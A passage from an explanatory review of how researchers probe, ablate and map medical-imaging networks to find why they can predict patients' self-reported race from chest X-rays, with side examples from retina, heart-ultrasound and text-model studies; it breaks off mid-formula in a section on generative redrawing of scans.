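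A flexible probe may detect information in the features that no weighted total of them can reveal. Suppose that *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each either +1 or −1, and that patients belong to one group if the signs match and to the other if they differ. A linear probe cannot separate the groups, but a probe with a hidden layer can. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe reached 89.0% and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3%. However, the probe with a hidden layer scored 93.0% on the random labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from ELMo. Another reason to prefer a linear probe for the last features of a disease network is that the disease prediction layer is also linear, so the probe tests for information in a form that this layer could use.

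Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained network. Accuracy barely distinguished the two, as linear probes for part of speech reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network. But selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, where the probe seems to have relied more on identifying individual words. Similar AUCs for the ImageNet and disease X-ray networks likewise do not prove that their features encode race in the same way.

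Control tasks test a probe on random labels, on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for any success. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this assumption because the features may contain the information needed to predict the labels. The paper's own method scored 74% on a control task, which made it appear the least selective of the methods compared, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes in their 2026 survey.

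Assigning random labels to individual patients wouldn't work as a control for X-ray probes. A probe can reuse a label it memorized for a word when that word recurs in a new sentence, but when researchers keep training and test patients apart, a label memorized for one patient doesn't help with another. Confounders are a bigger worry. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted race from heart ultrasound videos less accurately than age or sex, apparently by relying on known confounders. A probe's predictions could also depend on confounders.

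*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that could be adapted to this problem. The study probed the internal states of two language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. Since some positions had higher success rates than others, a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. For X-rays, researchers could shuffle race labels among scans from the same machine, so that a probe that only detected the machine would do no better than its control.

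### A sentiment detector inside a text predictor

Probes have also uncovered abilities in models that write text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network at OpenAI to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The values of the network's 4,096 units served as its features. Its training objective did not involve classifying reviews as positive or negative.

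The team then fitted a linear probe for sentiment. To the usual training error they added a penalty on the size of the weights:

penalty = λ(|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*₄₀₉₆|)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, so the probe tends to keep only the features it needs. In OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), researchers noticed that the probe used surprisingly few units, and then found one unit that carried nearly all the information. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units.

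On a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the probe needed only 11 labeled examples to match an earlier network trained on 6,920.

Radford and colleagues also showed that the model used this unit when generating text. When they fixed its value at +1, the model produced positive reviews, and at −1 it produced negative ones, though some of these still contained a positive sentence. A probe alone could not have shown that the unit affected the model's output, because probing leaves the output unchanged.

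The researchers chose product reviews because they hoped to find good features for sentiment, so the discovery was only partly an accident. But they were "very surprised" that the model had learned a concept like sentiment from predicting characters, and that they could locate it in a single unit.

### Detectors that disagree about the same features

Probes are one of many methods for finding demographic information in features, and the methods often disagree. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) put more than 20 of them into a free toolkit and compared 13. They first measured false alarms on artificial features with no difference between groups. Three methods raised an alarm every time. A geometric method did so with 256 or more features, and a frequency-based method did so with 512. In a test with 128 features, the probe and a method that looks for clusters matching the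 demographic attribute raised no false alarms.

The team then applied the methods to features from seven networks on 2,000 CheXpert samples, and from four networks on about 1,500 MIMIC-CXR samples. Most were general-purpose image networks, not disease detectors. The table shows on how many networks three of the methods detected sex and race:

| Method | Sex, CheXpert | Race, CheXpert | Sex, MIMIC-CXR | Race, MIMIC-CXR |
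|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Clustering | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Statistical tests on single features | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Cajas and colleagues suggest that the features encode sex in a simple, linear way and race in a more scattered or nonlinear way. If so, an auditor using linear probes could wrongly conclude that a model holds no information about race.

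This explanation fits poorly with the earlier studies, in which linear probes did predict race from chest X-ray features. The difference may come from the toolkit's cut-off, which treats a probe accuracy of 70% as a sign of high risk. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width in two equally large groups, an AUC of 0.78 corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%. A probe as good as the one from Glocker and colleagues could easily fall just short of 70%, especially with so few scans to learn from. The toolkit's probe also failed to flag age on any network, although age is clearly visible in chest X-rays. Cajas and colleagues note that their cut-offs hide differences between attributes. On every network, the methods that flagged age were the same ones that flagged race.

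Because no single method was reliable, the team recommends counting how many agree. For race on CheXpert, six or seven of the 13 methods raised an alarm. After the team excluded the three methods that always do, the count was three or four of ten. Even this lower count includes the frequency-based method, which gave false alarms on all the artificial data with 512 features. RAD-DINO, one of the medical-imaging networks, has 768 features. Of the nine methods that remain without the frequency-based one, only clustering detects race in RAD-DINO's features on MIMIC-CXR.

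## Altering the image and the training data to find the signal

A network trained on race labels shows that chest X-rays contain information about race, but not what that information is. Researchers look for it by ablation, which means removing or degrading part of the image or the training data and checking whether the predictions get worse. If a network can still predict race from images without visible bones, the signal can't lie in the bones alone.

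How much an ablation proves depends on whether researchers alter the images before or after training. They can alter all the images and then train a new network on them. If that network does well, whatever remains in the images is enough to predict race. They can also train on intact images and alter only the test images. This takes less work, but a drop in the AUC is ambiguous, since the network may fail only because the altered images look unlike its training data. Gichoya and colleagues used both approaches, mostly on MIMIC-CXR, and the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues gives the most detailed figures.

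### Filters, resolution and noise

Some of the ablations change how much fine or coarse detail an image contains. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves carry broad shapes such as the outline of the chest, and fast waves carry edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps only the waves slower than a chosen cutoff, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter keeps only the waves faster than the cutoff, which leaves faint edges and grain. The team trained new networks on the filtered images.

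Low-pass filtering did little harm until the circle had shrunk to a diameter of about 10, by which point the images were badly blurred. With high-pass filtering, the AUC stayed high up to a diameter of 100, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. Other filters kept or removed a ring of frequencies between two diameters. These are the AUCs for telling White patients from everyone else:

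| Frequencies left in the image | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94 |
| Only 10 to 25 | 0.86 |
| Only 50 to 75 | 0.87 |
| Only 100 to 125 | 0.84 |
| Only 125 to 150 | 0.75 |
| All except 10 to 25 | 0.90 |
| All except 10 to 150 | 0.82 |

The rings from 10 to 25 and from 100 to 125 share no frequencies, yet either one alone gives an AUC of about 0.85. This rules out a signal that exists only in fine texture, such as the grain of a particular detector, or only in large shapes. Even the mildest of these filters gave an AUC of 0.91 rather than 0.94, so a small part of each drop may come from the training set-up.

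The team also shrank the images and trained a ResNet-34 at each size:

| Image size in pixels | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 40 × 40 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 80 × 80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 160 × 160 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

An AUC of 0.63 for 4 × 4 images is weak, but it is striking that it exceeds 0.5 at all, since each image has only 16 brightness values. Those values may reveal little more than a patient's size and position. The rest of the table shows that most of the signal requires a moderately detailed picture, and very little of it requires detail finer than 160 × 160 pixels. A microscopic pattern in the tissue or the detector is therefore unlikely to be the main source.

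The team added noise or blur only to the test images. The preprint's table gives AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for noisy images and 0.59 to 0.64 for blurred ones, but the text of both versions of the study gives higher ranges, 0.74 to 0.80 for noise and 0.64 to 0.72 for blur. Whichever figures are right, the drop probably overstates how much information the blur destroyed, because networks trained from the start on 40 × 40 images, which also lack fine detail, scored above 0.80.

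### Bones, lungs and ninths of the image

Average bone density differs between Black and White Americans, so Gichoya and colleagues tested whether the networks were relying on bone brightness. They capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum and trained new networks. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and about 0.94 on CheXpert, so bone brightness is not necessary for the prediction. However, the cap does not erase the shapes of the ribs, and they note that they could not check how much bone remained visible.

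They next used an automatic outlining program to separate the lungs from the rest of the chest. A network trained on whole images scored 0.93 to 0.94 on intact images, 0.85 to 0.87 on images with the lungs removed, and 0.68 to 0.74 on the lungs alone. So the lungs are not the only source of the signal, and the surrounding tissue seems to carry more of it. But the network had never trained on cut-out images, which may have lowered the last two scores. Images with the lungs removed also still show the lungs' size and outline, because the hole has the same shape.

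A cleaner test divided each image into a grid of nine squares. The team trained new networks on images with one square blacked out, and others on a single square enlarged to full size. Whichever square they removed, the AUC for White patients stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square left, the results depended on its position:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
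| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The team wanted to rule out cues such as the markers that technicians place in a corner of the image. Blacking out any one corner made almost no difference, so no single marker can explain the result. When the networks saw only one ninth of the image, the squares in the top row came close to the performance of the whole image, but the other six had AUCs of 0.82 or less. Gichoya and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that one ninth did almost as well as the whole in most cases. On chest CT, the networks did about equally well on slices from the top, middle and bottom of the chest. Covering the areas that saliency maps highlighted also left the AUC well above chance.

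### Why elimination can miss a signal

Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any region or frequency band that their networks depended on. A short calculation shows why removing one part at a time may fail to find a signal. Suppose that a network's scores for two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If *n* independent clues each separate the groups by *d*, the best combination of them separates the groups by *d*√*n*.

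Now suppose each of the nine squares holds an independent clue with *d* = 1. One square alone gives an AUC of 0.76, and all nine together give *d* = 3 and an AUC of 0.983. Removing any one square lowers *d* to 2.83 and the AUC to 0.977. An experimenter who removed each square in turn would see the AUC fall by 0.006 every time and might conclude that none of them mattered, even though together they contain the whole signal.

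The squares could also all repeat the same clue, in which case removing eight of the nine would have no effect. Real X-rays seem to contain a good deal of repetition. By the same formula, the three top squares alone would reach about 0.98 if their clues were independent, but the whole image gave only 0.94.

A signal that appears everywhere may still have a simple cause. A patient's build affects the shoulders, ribs, soft tissue and overall brightness of the image, so it would leave traces in almost every square and at almost every frequency. A setting on the X-ray machine would do the same. The ablations are good evidence against a cause confined to one place, such as a corner marker, but weak evidence against one that changes the whole image.

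Removing regions also can't distinguish between two features in the same place. *Mask of Truth* (2025) hid parts of medical images and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray networks. For networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, the AUCs showed no sign of a shortcut. But a network may focus on the correct region and still rely on the wrong feature within it, according to the study.

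### Body build, disease and age

The team also tested confounders directly, by training classifiers on facts about the patients without showing them any images:

| Information given to the classifier | Patients | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| 14 disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| 14 disease labels | CheXpert | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 |
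| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Emory chest X-rays | 0.64 to 0.65 |

All of these fall far short of the image networks. Holding a confounder roughly constant is a stronger test. If the networks recognized race through body-mass index, they should do much worse among patients with a similar index. On the Emory X-rays, they still had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 within each of four weight classes. Among MIMIC-CXR patients with no sign of disease, the AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.95.

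The team also compared results by age to test whether the networks detected the accumulated effects of discrimination and poor living conditions on health. If they did, race should become easier to predict as patients get older. In the preprint's figures, the AUCs rise from 0.90–0.92 at ages 20 to 40 to 0.95–0.96 at ages 60 to 80, then fall to 0.92–0.93 in the oldest patients. The team saw no meaningful difference. The group aged 60 to 80 also supplied the most training images, which could account for its slightly higher scores.

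When the team trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC for race was only 0.75, which fits badly with the other results. The main text of the article does not discuss this. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding patients, so the network may have had too little data to learn from, but disease could still be part of how the networks predict race.

Weak predictors can add up. An AUC of 0.61 corresponds to a separation of about *d* = 0.40, and by the formula above, 54 independent predictors of that strength would together reach an AUC of 0.98. Real traits overlap, so it would take more than 54. But a chest X-ray shows many traits, including heart size, rib shape, posture, the distribution of fat and muscle, and medical devices, while the team's combined classifier had only a handful of recorded facts. Two traits may also be predictive in combination even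 if neither predicts anything alone.

Holding a recorded measurement constant also doesn't hold constant the trait it represents. Two people with the same body-mass index can have very different builds, and an X-ray shows the difference. The article's summary says that race detection is "not due to proxies", which is a stronger claim than these tests support. Its discussion section is more careful and says that "an aggregation of these and other features could be partially responsible".

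### Race from counts of grey values

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) used 298,827 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and three American academic medical centres. For each image, they counted how many pixels had each grey value from 1 to 255 and converted the counts to percentages. The resulting list contains no shapes or positions.

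The best classifier combined many small decision trees and separated Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. Images of Black patients tended to have more dark pixels, in a range that covers background, skin, muscle and some lung, and fewer bright pixels of the kind bone produces.

The figure of 0.77 comes from all the hospitals pooled together, though. Within single sources, the tree-based classifiers scored between 0.58 and 0.74. Pooling can inflate an AUC if the hospitals differ both in their patients and in the look of their images. About 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images show Black patients, compared with 40% of the others. A classifier that did nothing but recognize MIMIC-CXR images could exploit this. For a yes-or-no clue,

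AUC = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

where *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups that show the clue. Here, 55% of the images of Black patients come from outside MIMIC-CXR, as do 28% of the images of other patients, which gives an AUC of 0.63 without any information about the patient's body. The reported scores fit this suspicion. The AUC was 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other hospitals combined, but it jumped to 0.77 when the team merged them.

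Grey values seem to carry some information about race within a hospital, though less than the headline suggests. As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, the link may be body build. A larger body absorbs more of the beam, which changes the mix of light and dark in the image.

They also tested whether networks needed differences in scanner, tube voltage or exposure to predict race. They used full X-ray images from a single scanner model and held the voltage and exposure within narrow limits. Networks trained on these images predicted race with an AUC of 0.99, the same as without these controls, so near-perfect prediction does not require those differences. On the same images, networks put only 47% of patients in the right body-mass category, so they are unlikely to have inferred race from body-mass index.

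The same controls made the grey-value networks' results erratic. Their AUC for separating Black patients from all others was 0.67 without controls, 0.75 with the voltage fixed and 0.40 with both settings fixed. An AUC of 0.40 is worse than guessing, so these results are weak evidence.

### How the hospital took the X-ray

Hospitals take chest X-rays from different directions. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, and the beam enters through the back. Patients too ill to stand often have their X-ray in bed, with the beam entering from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If patients of one race have bedside X-rays more often, the view contains some information about race.

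Lotter (2024) studied this kind of difference in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Lotter's work identified technical factors such as the view as major contributors to the detection of race. This challenges an argument by Gichoya and colleagues, who pointed out that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same process at the same locations, "presumably independently of race". The view can vary between patients even in one hospital with one type of machine. The controls in the study by Burns and colleagues did not hold the view constant either.

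The X-ray view alone can't explain an AUC of 0.98. If 80% of one group and 50% of another had bedside X-rays, telling the groups apart using only whether the X-ray was taken at the bedside would give an AUC of 0.65. The view could still contribute alongside other clues.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter also reduced a difference in underdiagnosis, or missed disease, between racial groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. In an invented example, a model with one shared threshold catches 80% of disease on bedside X-rays and 60% on standing ones. If 70% of the sick patients in group A have bedside X-rays, the model catches 74% of their disease. If only 40% of those in group B do, it catches 68%. Setting the thresholds so that the model catches 70% on both views removes the gap without retraining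 the model or telling it a patient's race.

Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale when they tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUC for disease differed significantly between racial groups. At a shared threshold, however, the false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other.

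*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Lotter's study, concluding that models tell racial groups apart by how hospitals acquired the images and not by anatomy. It uses a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The system samples 20 images from each set, has a language model propose differences, and then scores each proposal against the full sets. It is doubtful that this method can establish the conclusion. On test pairs with a known answer, the system's top proposal was right 47% of the time, and 23% of the time on the hardest pairs. The system can also find only differences that fit into a short description, whereas Gichoya and colleagues obtained high AUCs from images in which radiologists saw nothing they could describe. The result supports acquisition as a contributor but does not exclude anatomy.

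### Preprocessing that removes part of the signal

If part of the signal comes from outside the lungs or from the contrast of the image, altering the images before training might keep a disease model from encoding race. Sutariya and Petersen tried this with a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR to detect disease. They compared unaltered images with three treatments: blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and evening out the contrast. They then fitted a race probe to each network's frozen features and tested it on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert:

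| Treatment | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Blacking out | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Cropping | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Contrast | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the AUC for race on CheXpert, the outside dataset from Stanford, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. The drop was larger than the variation across five repetitions of the experiment, so chance in training does not explain it. But cropping changed nothing on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset on which the probe was trained. If the cropped features held less information about race, the probe should have done worse there too. The drop on CheXpert may mean only that the cues the probe learned in Boston transferred less well to Stanford.

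Even without any treatment, the probe's AUC was far below the roughly 0.78 that Glocker and colleagues got from their disease network on CheXpert. Sutariya and Petersen had already limited their data to frontal views and one image per patient, and had randomly rotated and flipped the training images. They suggest that such precautions leave less for preprocessing to remove. The two studies also differ in their racial categories and training data, so the gap does not measure the effect of the precautions.

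### Heart ultrasound and unbalanced training data

Researchers can also alter the mix of patients. Duffy and colleagues did this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, using 433,469 heart ultrasound videos from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, and 99,909 from Stanford. Their Stanford network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, but race with only 0.71 to 0.74. On the Cedars-Sinai videos, its AUCs for race fell to between 0.63 and 0.71.

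They then deliberately made sex a confounder in the task of separating White patients from all others. At a bias of 50%, both groups were half male. At 80%, men made up 80% of the White patients and 20% of the rest. At 100%, all the White patients were male and all the others were female. The team repeated the experiment with age, split at 65, and kept the number of training videos constant.

As the bias grew, the AUC for "race" rose from 0.53 to 0.85. At the upper end it approached the network's AUC for predicting sex or age itself, as expected if the network had learned only to recognize men or older people. In the reverse experiment, racial imbalance in the training data had little effect. The AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age. Sex and age leave strong traces in a heart ultrasound, so the networks could predict them without relying on a proxy.

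A rise to 0.85 is possible only if the test patients have a similar imbalance. Among ordinary patients at Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so even a perfect detector of sex would separate those groups with an AUC of 0.52. The experiment therefore also shows why internal validation can't expose a confounder.

Ordinary confounders may explain the modest results without any artificial bias. A simple classifier given only lists of patients' other illnesses, and no video, separated White from other patients at Cedars-Sinai with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the networks trained on videos from that hospital. Duffy and colleagues stress that such differences in health partly reflect unequal living conditions and access to care. They warn against concluding from race prediction that races are biologically distinct.

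For chest X-rays, the combined confounders leave much of the networks' performance unexplained, because they reached an AUC of only 0.65 and the networks more than 0.95. Low resolution does not explain why ultrasound gives a much weaker signal, since the videos measured 112 × 112 pixels and X-rays of 80 × 80 pixels were enough for an AUC of 0.90. An X-ray may contain more of the relevant clues, anatomical or technical, because it shows the whole chest, while an ultrasound video shows little besides the heart.

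### Beer and refried beans

Hill and colleagues (2024) showed that confounders can let a network predict traits with no plausible link to the body part in the image. They trained networks on knee X-rays from a large American study of arthritis to predict whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the networks' accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls it moderate. The networks could draw on differences between X-ray machines and between the participating clinics. If people near one clinic eat fewer beans, for instance, a network that recognizes the clinic's machine can predict their diet better than chance.

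Removing such cues helped very little. According to Dartmouth Health, the networks could learn the year an X-ray was taken, and when the researchers blocked one cue, the networks used another that they had not used before. The same redundancy makes image ablation hard to interpret, because the AUC may hardly change when a cue is removed, even if the original network relied on it heavily.

Networks trained to predict race from chest X-rays worked nearly as well at other hospitals, so they are very unlikely to rely on a purely local artefact. This does not establish a biological cause, because a habit common to American hospitals, such as taking X-rays of the sickest patients in bed, would carry over to other hospitals just as a physical trait would.

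## Saliency maps and other ways to show what a model looks at

A saliency map marks the pixels in an image to which a trained network's output is most sensitive. It needs only one network and one image, so it is quicker than ablation, which requires a new test, and often a new network, for every part of the image that researchers remove.

### How to compute a gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model whose score *S* is just a weighted sum of an image's pixels:

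*S*(*I*) = *w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*I*ₙ + *b*

Brightening pixel *i* by one unit changes the score by *w*ᵢ, so the size of the weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. Close to any particular image *I*₀, however, it behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and the derivative of the score gives the weights:

*w*ᵢ = ∂*S*/∂*I*ᵢ, calculated at *I* = *I*₀

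The saliency of pixel *i* is the absolute value |*w*ᵢ|. In a colour image, each pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue, and its saliency is the largest.

The calculation works backwards through the network, as in training, but it leaves the weights fixed and continues to the pixels. One backward pass produces the whole map.

On everyday photographs, the marked pixels often lie on the object that the network recognized. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but the winner had trained specifically for locating objects. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, the team used colour to extend the marked area to the rest.

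A derivative describes only small changes around one image. Suppose a network's score is the smaller of 1 and *I*₁ + *I*₂, and that both pixels have a brightness of 1. Dimming either pixel slightly leaves the score at 1, so both derivatives are zero and the map shows nothing, even though blacking out both pixels would lower the score to 0. A variant called integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the derivative over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one. In the example, each derivative is 1 for the first half of the series and 0 for the second, so each pixel gets a value of 0.5, and the values add up to the score.

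Even an accurate map doesn't show what the network found in the marked area. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes this as showing the "where" without the "what". A highlighted patch over the heart could mean that the network responds to the heart's size, outline or brightness. The map also doesn't explain why that feature would be linked to the label.

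### What doctors saw in the retina maps

Poplin and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the retina their predictions depended on. They gave three ophthalmologists 100 maps for each attribute, in shuffled order, and asked them to tick the features that each map highlighted. The doctors did not know which attribute a map was for. The table gives the share of maps on which they agreed that a feature was highlighted:

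| Attribute | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nonspecific areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Current smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Long-term blood sugar | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body-mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

Poplin and colleagues made these maps with a technique called soft attention, not with gradients. For each attribute, they trained a network that was smaller and less powerful than the ones that produced the study's main results. It gives each area of the image a weight and bases its prediction on the weighted mixture, and the map shows the weights. The main networks may have relied on other areas.

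The vessels could plausibly show signs of age, smoking and high blood pressure. For sex, the study emphasizes the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but the doctors ticked the vessels almost as often. The two are also hard to separate on a map, because the main vessels enter the eye through the disc.

The blood-pressure rows are harder to explain. Systolic and diastolic pressure are the high and low points of the same pulse, and they tend to rise together. The main network predicted them about equally well, accounting for 36% of the variation in systolic pressure and 32% in diastolic. Yet the maps highlighted vessels in 98% of cases for systolic pressure and only 29% for diastolic. Poplin and colleagues suggest that nonspecific maps reflect a signal spread more widely over the image. The small diastolic network may also have learned its task badly, or the two networks may have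 learned different cues for similar information.

Researchers who measured retinas by hand have found several differences between the sexes around the optic disc that a saliency map could not tell apart. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school* describes earlier work by the same team on young adults. In that work, women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc than men's, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A classifier based on such measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78, which is far above chance but leaves much of the networks' performance unexplained.

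### Race maps without a pattern

For race, Gichoya and colleagues used a method called Grad-CAM. An image network's later layers produce many small grids of numbers, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the score over each grid *A*ₖ to get a weight αₖ, then combines the grids:

map = max(0, α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + …)

The resulting map is coarse because a DenseNet-121 reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid. Software then stretches those 49 cells to cover the scan.

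Banerjee and colleagues made saliency maps for randomly chosen chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck, including some where the network got the patient's race wrong. Five radiologists examined the maps. The team reported in a preprint that no anatomical structure stood out as important to the network's decision. This was a judgement by eye, without blinded counts like those Poplin and colleagues collected.

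The team also hid the highlighted areas of chest X-rays and tested the original network on what remained. The preprint's table shows the AUC falling from 0.93 to 0.88 for Asian patients and from 0.94 to 0.79 for Black and White patients. The preprint's text gives values above 0.86, while Gichoya and colleagues report at least 0.67 in the journal article. All the figures are well above chance, but they differ on how much of the signal was lost.

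The masks also hid more than the maps had marked. The team covered each image's highlighted pixels with the smallest rectangle that contained them all, so if the map marked two small patches in opposite corners, the rectangle would have covered almost the entire X-ray. The network had also never trained on images with a blank rectangle. A useful comparison would be a rectangle of the same size in a random position. If it lowered the AUC just as much, the maps would have identified nothing special. The experiment shows that the network could still predict race without the marked areas, but those areas may hold more of the signal than others of the same size.

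### Why diffuse signals produce poor maps

A saliency map works well when the sign a model relies on is in one part of the image. If a network recognizes pacemakers in images of the chest, only changes to the device's pixels affect the score, so the device should stand out on the map.

A signal spread across an image can support an equally accurate prediction and leave no visible mark. Suppose that each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image differs slightly and independently between two groups. An AUC of 0.98 requires the two groups' combined scores to lie 2.90 standard deviations apart. This separation grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so each pixel needs a difference of only 2.90/224, or 0.013 standard deviations, which would give it an AUC of 0.504 on its own. The best classifier would weight all the pixels equally, and its gradient map would be a uniform grey.

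Software often rescales a map so that its highest value appears bright. Tiny accidental differences between the weights would then show up as conspicuous patches, which would be in different places for another network trained on the same task. The figure of 0.013 is too small because neighbouring pixels in a real X-ray are far from independent. But a signal such as overall exposure or body build would have much the same effect on the map.

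We would therefore expect inconsistent maps if information about race is spread over the whole chest, as the filter and patch tests also suggest, but a defective mapping method could produce them too.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether popular saliency methods depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backward, and recomputed the maps after each step. A map that explains the network's decisions should change a great deal, because randomizing the weights erases what the network learned.

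They ran the test on a large network for everyday photographs and on smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, did not change, and neither did those from combining it with Grad-CAM. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture and needs no training. Since the outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", a person checking the maps by eye would probably have approved them.

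In the integrated gradients maps, a bird was still recognizable after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score, no longer matched those in the original map.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize digits. The paper mentions that another group had used this method in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images, so the problem was relevant to medicine.

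The results of these tests depend on the images used. If an image contains one object on an empty background, nearly any map will mark the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked the object each network was trained to identify, and the maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The earlier failure may have been due as much to the test images as to the method.

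Grad-CAM passed the original checks, so insensitivity to the network's weights is unlikely to explain the lack of a pattern in the race maps. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network, and such a map can still mark the wrong pixels. Nobody has a correct map for race prediction to compare the results with.

### Redrawing the scan to change the prediction

Another approach is to generate images that show what the network responds to. Simonyan and colleagues did this in 2013 by starting from a blank image and adjusting its pixels to maximize the score for a class, with a penalty on extreme values. The resulting pictures mixed many aspects of the class, which Lang and colleagues wanted to separate.

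Their method, StylEx, begins with a trained classifier, such as one that predicts race. The team then trains a second network, a generator, to redraw each scan from a list of numbers. Training rewards the generator if the copy looks like the original and if the classifier responds to both in the same way, so it has to preserve the details that matter for the prediction. The team then changes one number at a time and measures the effect on the classifier:

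Δⱼ = *C*(*G*(*s* + *a*σⱼ*e*ⱼ)) − *C*(*G*(*s*))

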